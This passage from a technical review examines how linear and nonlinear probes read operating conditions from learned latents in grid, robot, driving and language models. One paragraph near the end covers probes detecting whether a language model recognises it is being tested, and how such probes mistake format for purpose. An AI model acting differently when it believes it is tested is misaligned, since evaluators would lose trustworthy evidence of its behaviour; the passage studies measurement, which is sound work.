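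For an operator who only wants a classifier, accuracy on realistic new cases is the right test, so the circularity is not a problem. It matters when someone claims that the encoder discovered the operating conditions or wants to reuse its latent representation for another decision. The same caution applies to robot world models trained with safety labels.

### Conditions that were never labelled

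One informative test is to probe for something the encoder had no labels for, such as total load, the share of wind power or the topology. Engineers could train the 2025 encoder on three of the four criteria, freeze it and fit a linear probe for the fourth.

The probe could still succeed through a correlation with the training labels. Suppose half the cases are secure, with an average load of 90% of nominal, and half are insecure, with an average of 115%. Suppose also that the load varies within each group with a standard deviation of 12 points. A latent that contained only the security label would let a probe predict the average load of each group. The differences between groups account for a variance of 12.5² = 156, and those within groups for 12² = 144, so

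R² = 156 / (156 + 144) = 0.52.

The probe results would suggest that the latent encodes load, even though it encodes only whether each case is secure. Fitting and scoring the probe separately on secure and insecure cases would reveal the mistake, because R² would fall to about zero in both groups.

Topology needs similar care because it usually changes along with other conditions. In *A unified power-grid representation for reuse across network structures and computational tasks*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) generated matched cases that start from the same loads and generation but have zero, one or two lines disconnected. A probe that distinguishes these cases is more likely to be detecting the topology itself.

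### Unseen contingencies and topologies

When a test pools several contingencies, a classifier can score well without using the operating condition. In the data of Arowolo and colleagues, the share of stable cases ranges from 9% for one contingency to 99% for another. Always answering "stable" would be right 56% of the time, and giving the more common answer for each contingency would raise that to about 77%. A probe can use the same shortcut if the encoder receives the contingency as an input, so engineers should report scores for each contingency separately.

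Holding out a contingency removes the shortcut only if nothing similar remains in the training data. The 22 contingencies occur at 11 buses, and those at the same bus often have similar outcomes. At bus 29, for example, 9% of cases are stable after one contingency and 10% after the other. Arowolo and colleagues therefore ran two tests, each time giving the foundation model ten labelled examples of the new contingency. Its balanced accuracy was 87% when only that contingency had been held out, and 80% when all contingencies at the same bus had been held out. The 80% figure is the better estimate of how the model would perform on a fault at a new bus.

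This test cannot be applied to the conditional encoders as they stand. A new contingency would need a new position in the list c, or new masked neurons, and the weights attached to either would be untrained. Arowolo and colleagues instead describe a fault by its electrical distance from eight reference buses, so a new location has a meaningful position relative to the known ones.

Huang and colleagues distinguish a grid topology that is new only to the classifier from one that is also new to the encoder. Only the second tests whether the encoder can handle a new grid. *Intelligent Domain Adaptation for Power System Transient Stability Assessment* (2026) aligns the features of old and new operating scenarios, and reports accuracy 0.5% to 5% higher than that of conventional methods. This alignment is useful in operation, but the accuracy no longer measures how the encoder handles an unseen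 scenario, because the encoder has already been adapted to it.

### The same encoder without the label term

Retraining the encoder with β set to zero and the same architecture, random seed, data and number of training steps is the most direct test of what the labels contributed. If a linear probe still separates secure and insecure states almost as well, the separation did not depend on the labels. If the probe's score falls sharply, the labels produced most of the separation.

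The grid studies already produce encoders that would allow something close to this comparison. Sun and colleagues have an encoder trained without labels at the end of pre-training, and Za'ter and colleagues have one at the end of the warm-up. Saving and probing these encoders would take little extra work, but they have had less training than the final ones, so a lower score would not be entirely due to the missing labels. Sun and colleagues do compare their encoder with principal components, but that comparison removes the labels and also replaces a deep nonlinear network with a linear method.

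The nearest published result is from Huang and colleagues, who trained an encoder without stability labels by reconstructing hidden groups of measurements in 6,866 operating cases from 67 families of grids. They then froze the encoder and trained a separate network to predict transient stability from its output and a description of the fault. Accuracy was within 0.8 percentage points of what they got when they also trained the encoder on the stability task, so the labels added little to the encoder's output that this network could use.

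However, the network that takes the latent as input is nonlinear, with two attention layers, so the result does not show whether a hyperplane could do the same. *When Does Self-Supervised Learning Transfer to Time-Series Tasks?* (2026) uses a design that would answer this. It fits both a linear classifier and a small neural network to the frozen encoder, then repeats both fits on an untrained encoder of the same size. A study of a grid encoder should report the linear scores for each stability criterion and each contingency.

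## What a low score means

Suppose a probe fails to separate heavy load from light load, even after the engineer has checked the labels, the data split and the penalty. This failure has four common explanations, each with its own check.

| Explanation | Check |
|---|---|
| The sensors never recorded the condition | Train a supervised model to predict the condition from the raw data |
| Training gave the encoder no reason to keep the condition | Retrain the same encoder with a prediction target that depends on the condition |
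| The latent holds the condition in a nonlinear form | Fit a nonlinear probe, or add products of latent coordinates to the linear one |
| The condition makes no difference to the task | Give the downstream component the true condition and see whether its decisions improve |

It is sensible to start with the sensors, because no change to the encoder or the probe can make up for missing data.

### What the sensors recorded

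An ordinary colour camera cannot measure temperature, so a low score for temperature would not mean the encoder had failed. The cause of a low score is usually less obvious. PokeWorld, the pushing simulation by Tan and colleagues, is useful in these cases because it sets every hidden condition exactly.

In each episode, the robot finger pushes an object with a new mass m, drag coefficient γ and contact stiffness k. The object's velocity v follows

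m dv/dt = F_contact − γmv + F_wall, with F_contact = k d^{3/2},

where d is how far the finger presses into the object. A gliding object slows in proportion to e^{−γt}, whatever its mass. Mass determines how much a push changes the speed. Stiffness determines the height and duration of the force peak at contact, but hardly affects the object's path.

Before testing any encoder, Tan and colleagues trained small recurrent networks to estimate each quantity from 16 consecutive time steps (0.8 seconds). The table gives R² on held-out windows in which the finger touched the object. All the networks also received the commands sent to the finger.

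| Data given to the network | Mass | Drag | Stiffness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object's track, extracted from the images | 0.41 | 0.14 | −0.03 |
| The same, plus finger motion and touch | 0.71 | 0.41 | 0.78 |
| Object's true motion, plus finger motion and touch | 0.83 | 0.63 | 0.85 |

The stiffness result depended on touch data. Drag was hard to estimate even from the object's true motion, because it shows clearly only when the object glides freely. On free glides, images alone were enough to estimate drag with an R² of 0.99. The check therefore needs recordings from moments when the condition has an effect. Road friction, for example, would look unobservable if every recording came from a car cruising at a steady speed.

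### What training gave the encoder reason to keep

Tan and colleagues then trained six world models with the same data, architecture and amount of computation. All six learned to predict their own future latents, and some also learned to predict future sensor readings. A linear probe on each frozen model gave these R² scores, again on windows with contact:

| Inputs | Sensor readings predicted | Mass | Drag | Stiffness |
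|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images | None | 0.13 | 0.07 | −0.03 |
| Images, finger motion, touch | None | 0.21 | 0.14 | −0.01 |
| Images | Finger motion | 0.17 | 0.09 | −0.01 |
| Images | Touch | 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.43 |
| Images | Finger motion, touch | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.47 |
| Images, finger motion, touch | Finger motion, touch | 0.29 | 0.12 | 0.50 |

The second row is the case described earlier, in which touch was an input but stiffness stayed unreadable. Missing data cannot explain that.

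The training loss can explain a low score. A model that minimises squared error learns to predict the average of its target given its inputs, so retaining information about a condition lowers the loss only if the condition shifts that average. Stiffness barely changes where the object goes, so it hardly helps predict future latents, but it strongly affects the peak force that the touch sensor will record.

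Two further experiments support this explanation. Tan and colleagues first varied the weight that the touch loss gave to time steps with contact. As they lowered it from 4 to 1, 0.25 and 0, the stiffness score fell from 0.49 to 0.31, 0.10 and 0. They then trained the model directly on the true parameters, and the score rose to 0.92, so the network had enough capacity to represent stiffness. Both experiments used a single training run per setting, but the changes are large and in the expected direction.

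Small neural networks used as probes also scored zero for stiffness on the second model, as the linear probe had. But they scored zero for mass on that model too, where the linear probe had reached 0.21, so their zero for stiffness is weak evidence that the information was absent.

The fourth row of the table shows a weakness in the sensor check. The world model in that row received only images and commands. The supervised network had recovered nothing about stiffness from these, but the probe scored 0.43. The supervised network had received only the object's track from the images, while the world model saw whole frames, including the finger pressing into the object, which is probably where the extra information came from. A supervised model can fail because of how an engineer summarised its input, so it should receive the same data as the encoder.

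Other training choices can lower a score too. When a camera-only model predicted just the next frame's latent, 0.05 seconds ahead, R² for the object's velocity was 0.30. Adding predictions 4 and 16 steps ahead raised it to 0.64, because velocity changes the picture much more over 16 steps than over one. Putting too much weight on the penalty that keeps latents spread out can also lower a score. Reducing that weight from 0.3 to 0.005 raised the stiffness score from 0.13 to 0.57.

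### The same test on a real robot

Tan and colleagues repeated the comparison on RH20T, a collection of recordings from real robot arms with cameras and wrist force sensors. They fitted probes for the current force and for the force 0.4 seconds later, and tested them on tasks absent from training.

| Model, all receiving images, arm pose and force | Current force, R² | Future force, R² |
|---|---|---|
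| Untrained | 0.91 | 0.38 |
| Trained to predict latents only | −0.16 | −0.10 |
| Trained to predict latents, pose and force | 0.88 | 0.47 |

The untrained encoder preserved the force reading almost intact. Training with only latents as targets made the reading unrecoverable, and adding force as a target prevented this. The probe for future force was a small neural network, so its failure was not due to a restriction to linear boundaries. In a single training run on a second robot, the probe could again recover force on new tasks only from the model that received and predicted force.

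The model trained only on latents retained some information about force. A probe could still predict whether firm contact was about to begin, with an AUC of 0.85, compared with 0.71 for a model that received only images. An engineer could use this encoder for contact warnings but not to estimate force in newtons, so the probe should predict the quantity that the engineer's decision depends on.

### Conditions stored in a nonlinear form

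An encoder can keep everything that determines a condition and still fail the linear test. Suppose one latent coordinate, z₁, gives the speed of an electric motor, with a negative sign for reverse, and another, z₂, gives its torque. The motor drives its load when speed and torque have the same sign and brakes it when the signs differ. Suppose also that the recordings form four tight clusters of equal size:

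| z₁ | z₂ | z₁·z₂ | Motor | Side of the line z₁ + z₂ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | Driving | Above |
| −1 | −1 | 1 | Driving | Below |
| 1 | −1 | −1 | Braking | Below |
| −1 | 1 | −1 | Braking | Below |

This is the exclusive-or (XOR) problem, the same arrangement of clusters that gave logistic regression no usable information earlier. A classifier that labels everything above the line "driving" and everything below it "braking" gets three of the four clusters right, or 75%. No straight line can get all four right, because the two driving clusters have the same midpoint as the two braking clusters, so the convex hulls of the two classes overlap.

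Every linear score on these clusters has an AUROC of exactly 0.5, so the 75% accuracy is not a partial success. If the motor ran forwards 95% of the time, a probe could reach 95% accuracy from torque alone, but it would be wrong whenever the motor reversed.

As before, adding the product z₁·z₂ as a third coordinate separates the classes completely. In physical terms, the product of speed and torque is the motor's mechanical power.

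Engineers seldom know in advance which product to add. A 64-number latent has 2,080 squares and pairwise products, and a linear probe on all of them could fit random labels on thousands of recordings. One solution is to use the first ten principal components and their 55 squares and pairwise products. This gives the probe 65 features, about as many as the original had, but it will miss a condition stored in the directions that PCA drops.

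### A driving model that stores speeds linearly and durations nonlinearly

In *Evaluating Physical Consistency and Plausibility in Generative Scenario Models for Autonomous Driving*, Mammen, Kayatas and Wagner (2026) compared linear and nonlinear probes on a variational autoencoder that compresses a highway manoeuvre, such as another car cutting in, into ten numbers. They trained the autoencoder on about 44,600 real manoeuvres, using labels for the type of manoeuvre to shape one of the ten numbers. They then probed for physical quantities that had no labels during training.

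| Quantity | Linear probe, R² | Nonlinear probe, R² |
|---|---|---|
| Sideways position at start and end | 0.95 to 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Speed at start and end | 0.94 to 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Acceleration in each of three phases | 0.20 to 0.54 | 0.50 to 0.67 |
| Duration of each phase | 0.07 to 0.11 | 0.46 to 0.66 |

Both probes scored about zero when random vectors replaced the latents, so the nonlinear probe was not simply memorising. The autoencoder had kept a good part of the manoeuvre's timing, though a linear test alone would have suggested otherwise. The remaining third to half of the variation may be lost, or a larger probe might recover it.

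Mammen and colleagues suggest that the latent describes the motion as a continuous whole, while the durations come from a model that divides each manoeuvre into three phases. If so, the low linear score partly reflects how engineers defined the durations. A duration is seldom a weighted sum of the recorded positions and speeds, so a linear test for it may score low even on the raw data.

The decoder's first layer made the durations much easier to read linearly. A linear probe on its output scored 0.46 to 0.65, almost the same as the nonlinear probe on the latent. So a downstream network with one ordinary hidden layer could probably use the durations, but a fixed threshold on a weighted sum could not. This does not prove that the decoder learned to extract them, since a wide layer of random weights can also make nonlinear information linearly readable.

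### Poorly read but used, and well read but misused

Drag in PokeWorld is more puzzling. The linear probe scored at most 0.14 on windows with contact. It did better on free glides with the model that received and predicted every signal, but still scored well below the supervised network. Yet that model's forecasts depended on drag almost exactly as they should. Tan and colleagues divided the change in predicted gliding distance with drag by the change in the simulator and got 1.04, where 1 is perfect, although the predicted distances were somewhat too short overall.

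A short calculation suggests how this could happen. An object moving at speed v glides a distance of

v(1 − e^{−γT})/γ

in time T. Over 0.8 seconds that is 0.66v at the lowest drag in PokeWorld (0.5) and 0.24v at the highest (4). Suppose the latent stores the coming distance in one coordinate and the current speed in another. The model can read its forecast straight off the first coordinate, but drag depends on the ratio of the two, which no weighted sum can compute exactly.

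When the finger was still pushing the object as the model made its forecast, the predicted glide hardly depended on drag. The model seems to account for drag only after its input has included the object slowing down.

Adding a training target that makes the condition readable can raise a low score, but the model's forecasts may still get the condition's effect wrong. Tan and colleagues trained another model to predict quantities in which each parameter appears linearly, such as the change in the logarithm of speed during a glide. The model also received the object's position and speed. A probe could read drag from this model, which was mentioned earlier, but the model's forecasts got the effect of drag backwards.

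Mass gave a similar result. The extra targets raised its R² from 0.10 to 0.48 at the start of a push, but the predicted effect of the push varied with mass only 23% as much as it should have, and the error did not fall. Stiffness was the exception. Its R² was 0.83, and the predicted effect varied with it 72% as much as it should have, because the model was also learning to predict the peak force itself. Engineers who change the training to raise a probe score should therefore also recheck the forecasts.

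### What theory promises about the form of a latent

Without further assumptions, unsupervised training is never guaranteed to produce a latent from which a linear probe can read the underlying factors. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that if the data come from two or more independent factors, infinitely many other sets of factors would produce exactly the same data. Each factor in these other sets depends on all the original ones. An algorithm trained only on the data cannot tell which set is the real one.

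A linear probe can handle some of the alternatives. If two factors follow a standard normal distribution, rotating them by 45 degrees leaves the distribution unchanged, and a probe can undo the rotation. But suppose the rotation angle grows with distance from the centre, at 180 degrees per unit. The distribution is still unchanged, but the point (1, 0) moves to (−1, 0) while (2, 0) returns to where it started. A straight boundary becomes a spiral, which a linear probe cannot fit.

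The theorem covers arbitrary data, but real data and networks have structure that may favour the useful solution. Locatello and colleagues tested this by training more than 12,000 models with six methods on seven image data sets. The random seed and the training settings mattered more than the method, and they found no reliable way to pick out the good models without labels. A low score from a single trained encoder may therefore be partly due to bad luck.

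Identifiability results state assumptions under which training must recover the true factors. Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026), in *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, proved one for LeJEPA, a method that makes the latents of related observations agree while keeping the latents as a whole close to a standard normal distribution. They assume that the factors are independent and normally distributed, that the latent has one coordinate per factor, and that each factor changes between observations as

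z′ = ρz + √(1 − ρ²)·η,

where η is fresh random noise and ρ, between 0 and 1, is the correlation between successive values. The best possible encoder then recovers the factors exactly, apart from a rotation or reflection.

The proof splits each latent coordinate into linear, quadratic, cubic and higher-order parts. Between successive observations, these parts have correlations of ρ, ρ², ρ³ and so on. If ρ is 0.9, the first three are 0.9, 0.81 and 0.73. Any nonlinear part therefore makes successive latents agree less, and training removes it.

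The same paper proves that, for worlds with independent factors and this kind of additive noise, only normally distributed factors have this guarantee. An experiment with a simulated two-joint arm illustrates how much the data matter. When Klindt and colleagues drew the joint angles from a normal distribution, linear regression recovered them from the image latents with an R² of up to 0.95. When the images showed the arm performing a task, R² depended on the time between paired images. It was 0.71 for one joint and −0.03 for the other with consecutive frames, and 0.80 and 0.78 with frames eight steps apart.

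Operating conditions often take only a few values, which puts them even further from a normal distribution. For example, a road is wet or dry, and a test motor runs at one of five loads. The theorem does not cover such conditions, so a low score on them does not mean that training went wrong. Even where the guarantee holds, it covers only the factors themselves, not every condition that depends on them. An encoder could recover a motor's speed and torque perfectly and still fail a linear test for braking.

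Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Identifiability of Controlled World Models*, extend the result to systems that respond to commands. They replace the single ρ with a condition on how predictable the factors are:

λ_min − λ_max² > 0,

where λ_min and λ_max are the shares of variance that the current state and command can predict, for the least and most predictable directions. Suppose a vehicle's speed is 90% predictable and the wind is 50% predictable. The left-hand side is then 0.5 − 0.81 = −0.31. A nonlinear function of speed may now be easier to predict than the wind, so the theorem no longer guarantees that the encoder keeps the wind in linear form. To recover the effect of every command, the data must also contain different commands in the same state. If a driver always braked equally hard on snow, the data could not show what gentler braking would do.

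A linear probe works even when the representation recovers the factors only up to a rotation, but individual coordinates can then look uninformative. If a rotation spreads friction evenly over 64 coordinates, each one alone gives an R² of 1/64, or about 0.016, while all of them together give 1. Zheng, Klindt and colleagues (2026) prove in *DSReg* that a further training step can undo the rotation, provided that no two factors affect exactly the same set of observed variables and that their effects do not cancel out. This step is worth adding when a person or a component will read single coordinates, but it would not raise the score of a probe that already uses all of them.

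### Conditions that call for the same action

An encoder can sometimes safely merge two conditions. In the earlier braking example, a car at 10 m/s can stop in time on both dry asphalt and packed snow, so the latent does not need to distinguish them at that speed. At 20 m/s the car can stop in time only on the asphalt, so merging them would be dangerous.

*RMA* (Kumar, Fu and colleagues, 2021), an influential early study, applied this idea to a walking robot. In simulation, an encoder compressed 17 numbers describing the robot and the ground, such as payload, motor strength and friction, into eight. The encoder was trained together with the walking controller, so the eight numbers only had to help the robot walk well. A second network then learned to estimate them from the last half second of movement, since a real robot cannot measure the 17 directly. Kumar and colleagues argue that the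 eight numbers need not match the "ground truth", as long as they produce the right action.

In simulated tests, the robot succeeded in 73.5% of runs. A version that explicitly estimated all 17 numbers succeeded in 56.5%, and one that used the true eight numbers succeeded in 76.2%. This suggests that the robot did not need to identify every condition to walk, although it does not show which conditions the encoder merged.

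If 17 operating-condition values vary independently, a linear probe on an eight-coordinate latent must score low on some of them, because their R² scores can add up to at most 8, an average of 0.47. For any encoder, the total can't exceed the number of latent coordinates, so the scores can't all be perfect when there are more independent conditions than coordinates.

In *Dynamics Are Learned, Not Told*, Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) apply the idea with less supervision. They point out that a heavier payload and higher friction can both appear as resistance to acceleration. Their encoder never receives mass or friction values. It learns to predict the robot's next state, and a second loss pulls together recordings made under the same physical settings. In one test, they varied mass during training but kept joint damping fixed. The encoder still arranged new damping values in order, apparently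 because damping resists motion much as extra mass does.

The evidence for that ordering is a t-SNE plot, which cannot establish how well a probe would do. Xu and colleagues report that the ordering fails if the new condition affects the motion much more than the conditions varied in training. Their method achieved clearly higher rewards than rapid motor adaptation on three of four simulated robots, but lower rewards on the fourth, a fast runner called HalfCheetah (5,799 against 6,636). They suspect that keeping similar conditions close together suppressed the abrupt reactions that running requires.

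Whether two conditions are equivalent also depends on the manoeuvre. Suppose a robot pushes a cart with a force of 10 newtons. A 2 kg cart without friction and a 1 kg cart with 5 newtons of friction both accelerate at 5 m/s², so an encoder trained only on pushing could represent them identically. When the pushing stops, the first cart keeps rolling and the second slows to a stop. A controller that has to stop the cart therefore has to distinguish them.

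An engineer can check whether a condition matters by giving the downstream component the condition's true value and seeing whether its decisions improve. The test has to cover every manoeuvre the system will perform, and the way the component is trained can hide a benefit. Tan and colleagues added new prediction networks to a frozen PokeWorld model and supplied the true mass, drag and stiffness. When the networks were trained to predict future latents, supplying these values barely reduced the error in the predicted effect of a push, from 0.33 to 0.31. When they were trained to predict the effect itself, the error fell from 0.19 to 0.14. For this check, engineers should therefore train the component on the decision it will have to make.

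## What a high score does not show

A high probe score on new drives does not show that training produced the separation, or that the probe depends on the condition itself rather than on something that accompanies it. The score may fall in new circumstances, or still be too low for a usable alarm. The component that receives the latent may also not use the information.

### Training may have added nothing

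Spotorno and colleagues tested the first possibility by comparing every trained encoder with an untrained copy. They used the commercial simulator CarMaker to simulate six vehicles, from passenger cars to an open-wheel racing car, with the same automated driver on the same 2.6 km circuit. For each vehicle, they trained models in five ways with three random seeds each, for a total of 90 models. The five ways differed in the speeds and starting points of the drives, whether the predictor received the driver's upcoming commands, and whether the prediction target included the commands.

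They then froze the encoders and fitted probes for six quantities: two position coordinates, heading, forward speed, sideways speed and turning rate. The table gives median R² averaged over the six. The untrained linear score and the raw-signal score come from a subset of 12 models.

| Input to the probe | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Trained latent | 0.913 to 0.931 | 0.968 to 0.974 |
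| Untrained latent | 0.928 | 0.984 to 0.988 |
| Raw half-second of signals | Not reported | 0.999 |

The untrained encoder scored higher with the nonlinear probe in 89 of the 90 pairs. Several pairs share an untrained encoder, so the comparisons are not all independent, but the direction of the difference is hard to doubt. Larger probes narrowed the median gap from 0.015 to 0.005, and the untrained encoder still scored higher in all 12 pairs that the researchers retested.

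This is because all six quantities are among the 22 signals the encoder receives, and a network with random weights passes most of its input through.

The probe scores also did not reflect large differences in how well the models forecast. The median nonlinear score hardly varied across the five ways of training, while the median R² of the one-second forecasts ranged from 0.757 to 0.887. Only 30 of the 90 models forecast better than assuming that all six quantities would stay the same for a second.

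A forecast can be accurate and still give the wrong effect for a change in command. If the forecast error at command u is sin(n²u)/n, the error never exceeds 1/n in magnitude, but its slope at u = 0 is n. With n = 100, every forecast is within 0.01 of the truth, yet the predicted rate of change at u = 0 is off by 100 units per unit of command.

Spotorno and colleagues measured this response directly by rerunning the simulation from identical starting points with a small half-second change in steering, accelerator or brake, then comparing the change in the car's motion with the change in the forecast. One second ahead, the models that received upcoming commands predicted changes only 32% to 50% as large as the real ones. The directions also matched poorly, with a cosine between 0.17 and 0.46 (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated). When the control change came just before the forecast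 instead, the predicted effect was five to nine times too large.

The likely cause is that the driver chose commands based on the car's state, so a model could forecast largely from the car's recent motion and learn little about what the commands do. A supervised forecaster trained on the same drives matched the direction much better, with a cosine of 0.76, but also got the size wrong. Part of the error therefore comes from the data, and the latent predictor adds more.

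These errors changed decisions. In each of 40 cases, the model chose among five to seven slightly different commands, aiming to finish close to a reference run in position, heading, speed and turning rate. The score was the normalised regret,

(cost of the chosen command − lowest cost) / (highest cost − lowest cost),

which is 0 for the best choice and 1 for the worst. Two groups of models averaged 0.549 and 0.575. Leaving the command unchanged scored 0.194, and beat the model for every vehicle in both groups. Correcting the forecasts for any constant error lowered the models' regret to 0.373, still worse than doing nothing. The same calculation with latents of the actual future gave 0.092 and 0.079, so the predictor caused most of the remaining error.

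Only the command tests revealed these faulty responses, and correcting them is difficult. Training the predictor further on measured responses cut the squared response error at another point on the track by a median of 21%, but made the forecast error 3.6 times as large. Adding a penalty for changing the original forecasts limited the increase in forecast error to 7%, while still cutting the response error by 16%.

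Leaving the commands out of the prediction target also helped, raising the forecast R² by 0.042 and reducing the response error in all six vehicles, while the probe score rose by only 0.006. These effects may differ in size in other settings, since the study used one route, one driver and noise-free signals, and mostly tested responses in one situation per vehicle.

### The probe may read a correlate

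Suppose a fleet's logs contain equal numbers of rainy and dry drives. Drivers slow down in the rain, so 90% of the rainy drives are slow and 90% of the dry ones are fast. Suppose also that the latent has a slowness coordinate (+1 for slow, −1 for fast) and contains nothing about rain.

A probe for rain will predict "rain" whenever the car is slow, and will be right 90% of the time. Holding out whole drives does not reveal the mistake, because drivers slow down in the rain in those drives too. Shuffling the labels between drives doesn't either, because it also breaks the link between the rain labels and speed.

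A crossed test does expose it. The test contains equal numbers of slow and fast drives in each kind of weather, and the probe scores 50% on them.

Real latents are more likely to contain some trace of both conditions. Suppose a second latent adds a rain coordinate that averages +1 in rain and −1 in dry weather, with normally distributed noise of standard deviation 1. Given plenty of log data, logistic regression arrives at

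log-odds of rain = 2 × (rain coordinate) + 2.2 × (slowness),

where 2.2 is ln(0.9/0.1), the evidence that speed alone provides in the logs. The table gives the percentage of drives that each probe classifies correctly.

| Latent, and data used to fit the probe | Logs | Rain, slow | Rain, fast | Dry, slow | Dry, fast | Crossed average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slowness only, logs | 90 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 50 |
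| Slowness and rain, logs | 93 | 98 | 46 | 46 | 98 | 72 |
| Slowness and rain, crossed data | 84 | 84 | 84 | 84 | 84 | 84 |

The probe that scores best on the logs misses more than half of the fast drives in the rain, which are the most dangerous. Refitting the probe on crossed data gives slowness no weight and shows that the latent contains useful information about rain. Refitting would not help with the first latent, where accuracy would stay at 50%.

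Fast driving in the rain may be too risky to stage on a road, though a watered test track or a simulator can supply it. Otherwise the exceptions already in the logs can serve as a small crossed test. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, propose a spuriousness score for this purpose:

ψ = |1 − A/A*|,

where A is the probe's accuracy on the exceptions and A* is that of a probe that cannot use the correlate. To get the second probe, an engineer can fit it at a single speed, with equal numbers of rainy and dry drives. In the example ψ is 1 − 46/84, or 0.45, and a probe that ignored speed would score 0.

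A second check compares the probe with the correlate alone. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the AUROC of a guess based only on a yes-or-no correlate as ½ + |β|/2, where β is the share of rainy drives that are slow minus the share of dry drives that are slow. Here β is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, so knowing only whether the car is slow gives an AUROC of 0.90. If a probe exceeds that, the latent contains something about rain beyond whether the car is slow. That extra information could still be a finer measure of speed, so scoring the probe within narrow speed bands is safer. A score below 0.90 does not show that information about rain is missing.

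Kumar and colleagues prove that a probe may use a correlate of the condition even when the condition itself is perfectly separable. Write each drive as (rain, slowness). Suppose most rainy drives lie at (1, 1), and the few fast ones, all in heavy rain, lie at (3, −1). The dry drives are the mirror images, (−1, −1) and (−3, 1). A boundary based on rain alone classifies every drive correctly, with a margin of 1. A boundary that weights both coordinates equally does too, with a margin of (1 + 1)/√2 = (3 − 1)/√2 = 1.41. A support vector machine maximizes the margin, so it selects the boundary that uses speed. A new fast drive in ordinary rain, at (1, −1), then lies exactly on the boundary.

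The same problem affects probes that test whether a language model's internal states distinguish a test from ordinary use. Test prompts tend to look like exams, so a probe may detect the format instead of the purpose. In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) fitted a probe on Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, to separate benchmark questions from users' chat messages. The probe classified as tests 94.5% of chat messages rewritten as benchmark-style questions and none of the conversational test prompts. A new probe, fitted on all four combinations of purpose and format, classified 7.2% and 100% as tests, respectively. That improvement is weaker evidence than the failure, because the new probe was fitted and evaluated on prompts from the same four sources and may have learned to recognise the sources. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes another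 precaution, building the probe from 16 pairs of prompts matched in style, length and topic.

### The score may not transfer or support a usable alarm

*Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift* (Mahato and Ren, 2026) tested whether a linear probe could detect that a robot was about to fail. OpenVLA is an open 7-billion-parameter model that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot arm movements. The researchers ran it 20 times on each of five simulated tasks. It succeeded in 57 of 100 episodes with clean images and in 17 of 100 when a black rectangle covered part of each image.

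They recorded the activations of one layer at every step and fitted a logistic regression to recognise the last steps before a failure. For layer 16, the results on failed episodes were:

| Image disturbance | AUROC | Average precision |
|---|---|---|
| Black rectangle, as in fitting | 0.972 | 0.352 |
| Shifted camera image, no refitting | 0.689 | 0.062 |

A baseline that measured how much the robot's actions changed under small image disturbances had an AUROC of 0.496 with the rectangle, which is about chance, and the activations were far more informative.

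In the first row, the average precision is much lower than the AUROC because the steps just before a failure are rare, as in the earlier example with ten times as many safe windows.

The second row shows how much of the score depended on the disturbance used for fitting. An AUROC of 0.689 is better than chance, so the probe detected something besides the rectangle, possibly poor image quality or progress through the task. A third disturbance, which changed the colours, caused no failures, so it could not be used to test the probe.

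Mahato and Ren turned the score into an alarm by setting a threshold at the 95th percentile of the scores on clean runs. A warning started after two consecutive steps above the threshold and lasted three steps, and a new one could not start for another five. The clean runs averaged 3.32 warnings per episode.

The threshold rule puts 5% of clean steps above the threshold, however good the probe is. The published warning rates imply about 380 steps per episode, so about 19 steps in each clean episode exceed the threshold. Some of the warnings may be correct, since OpenVLA failed 43% of the time on clean images. But a usable alarm would need a much higher threshold. Limiting false warnings to one per 100 episodes of that length would mean that they start at only about one step in 38,000. Mahato and Ren do not report how many failures the probe would still catch at such a threshold.

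Acting on a warning also changes the data. When each warning made the robot pause, the AUROC with the black rectangle fell from 0.972 to 0.815, and the probe gave about 10 warnings per episode. The probe was trained on states the robot reached without pausing, so a test on recorded runs could not show how well it would perform once its warnings made the robot pause.

The fitting and evaluation runs shared their tasks, starting positions and random seed, so a probe could recognise a familiar episode and roughly how far it had progressed. This is a form of the leakage described earlier. The labels are also uncertain, because automatic rules set the time of failure and nobody checked the labels by hand. The probe learned to recognise the last 20 steps, but the evaluation counted only the last 15. Mahato and Ren therefore describe their result as retrospective separability and do not claim prediction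 on independent episodes.

They recommend testing on new starting positions and seeds, fixing one failure window in advance, checking the failure times, and setting the threshold on separate clean runs. The results should include false alarms, misses and how much time each warning leaves for a response. They also recommend comparing against a baseline that uses only the camera images, to show whether the model's activations add anything. It would be sensible to fix the acceptable number of false alarms first and then report the share of failures caught at that level.

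### The model may not use the information

A model can keep information that its task does not need. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained models to decide whether one sentence follows from another. In one version of the training data, every main verb was in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. A probe still identified the tense of new sentences with 82.8% accuracy, compared with 82.9% when the model was trained on the same amount of ordinary text.

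Much of this information came from pretrained word vectors. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random word vectors instead, accuracy in reading tense fell to between 60% and 63%, still above the 50% expected by chance. In an artificial task, they inserted a letter into half of the strings at random, and the models kept information about it even though it was noise. Smaller representations kept less of it while doing the task equally well, so a high score from a very compressed latent is slightly better evidence that the information was useful in training.

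The reason the information is in the latent matters little for a new component that will be trained on it. But a claim that an existing model bases its decisions on the condition needs more evidence than a probe. In the PokeWorld simulation, for example, drag was easy to read from one model's latent, yet the model predicted the opposite of its actual effect.

A removal test erases the condition from the latent and checks whether the model's output gets worse. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, used a method called iterative nullspace projection (INLP). It fits a linear classifier with weights w and removes the component of every latent along w:

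z′ = z − (w·z)w/‖w‖².

It then fits another classifier to the altered latents and repeats until no linear classifier beats guessing the most common class. The rest of the model receives the final latents and is not retrained.

Elazar and colleagues applied this to BERT and measured how often it predicted the right word. Before they removed anything, it did so 94% of the time. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

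| Property removed | Most common class | Probe accuracy | Word accuracy after removal | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, 12 classes | 32% | 92% | 62% | 90% |
| Type of name (person, place and so on) | 86% | 94% | 83% | 93% |
| Start of a phrase | 59% | 85% | 94% | 94% |
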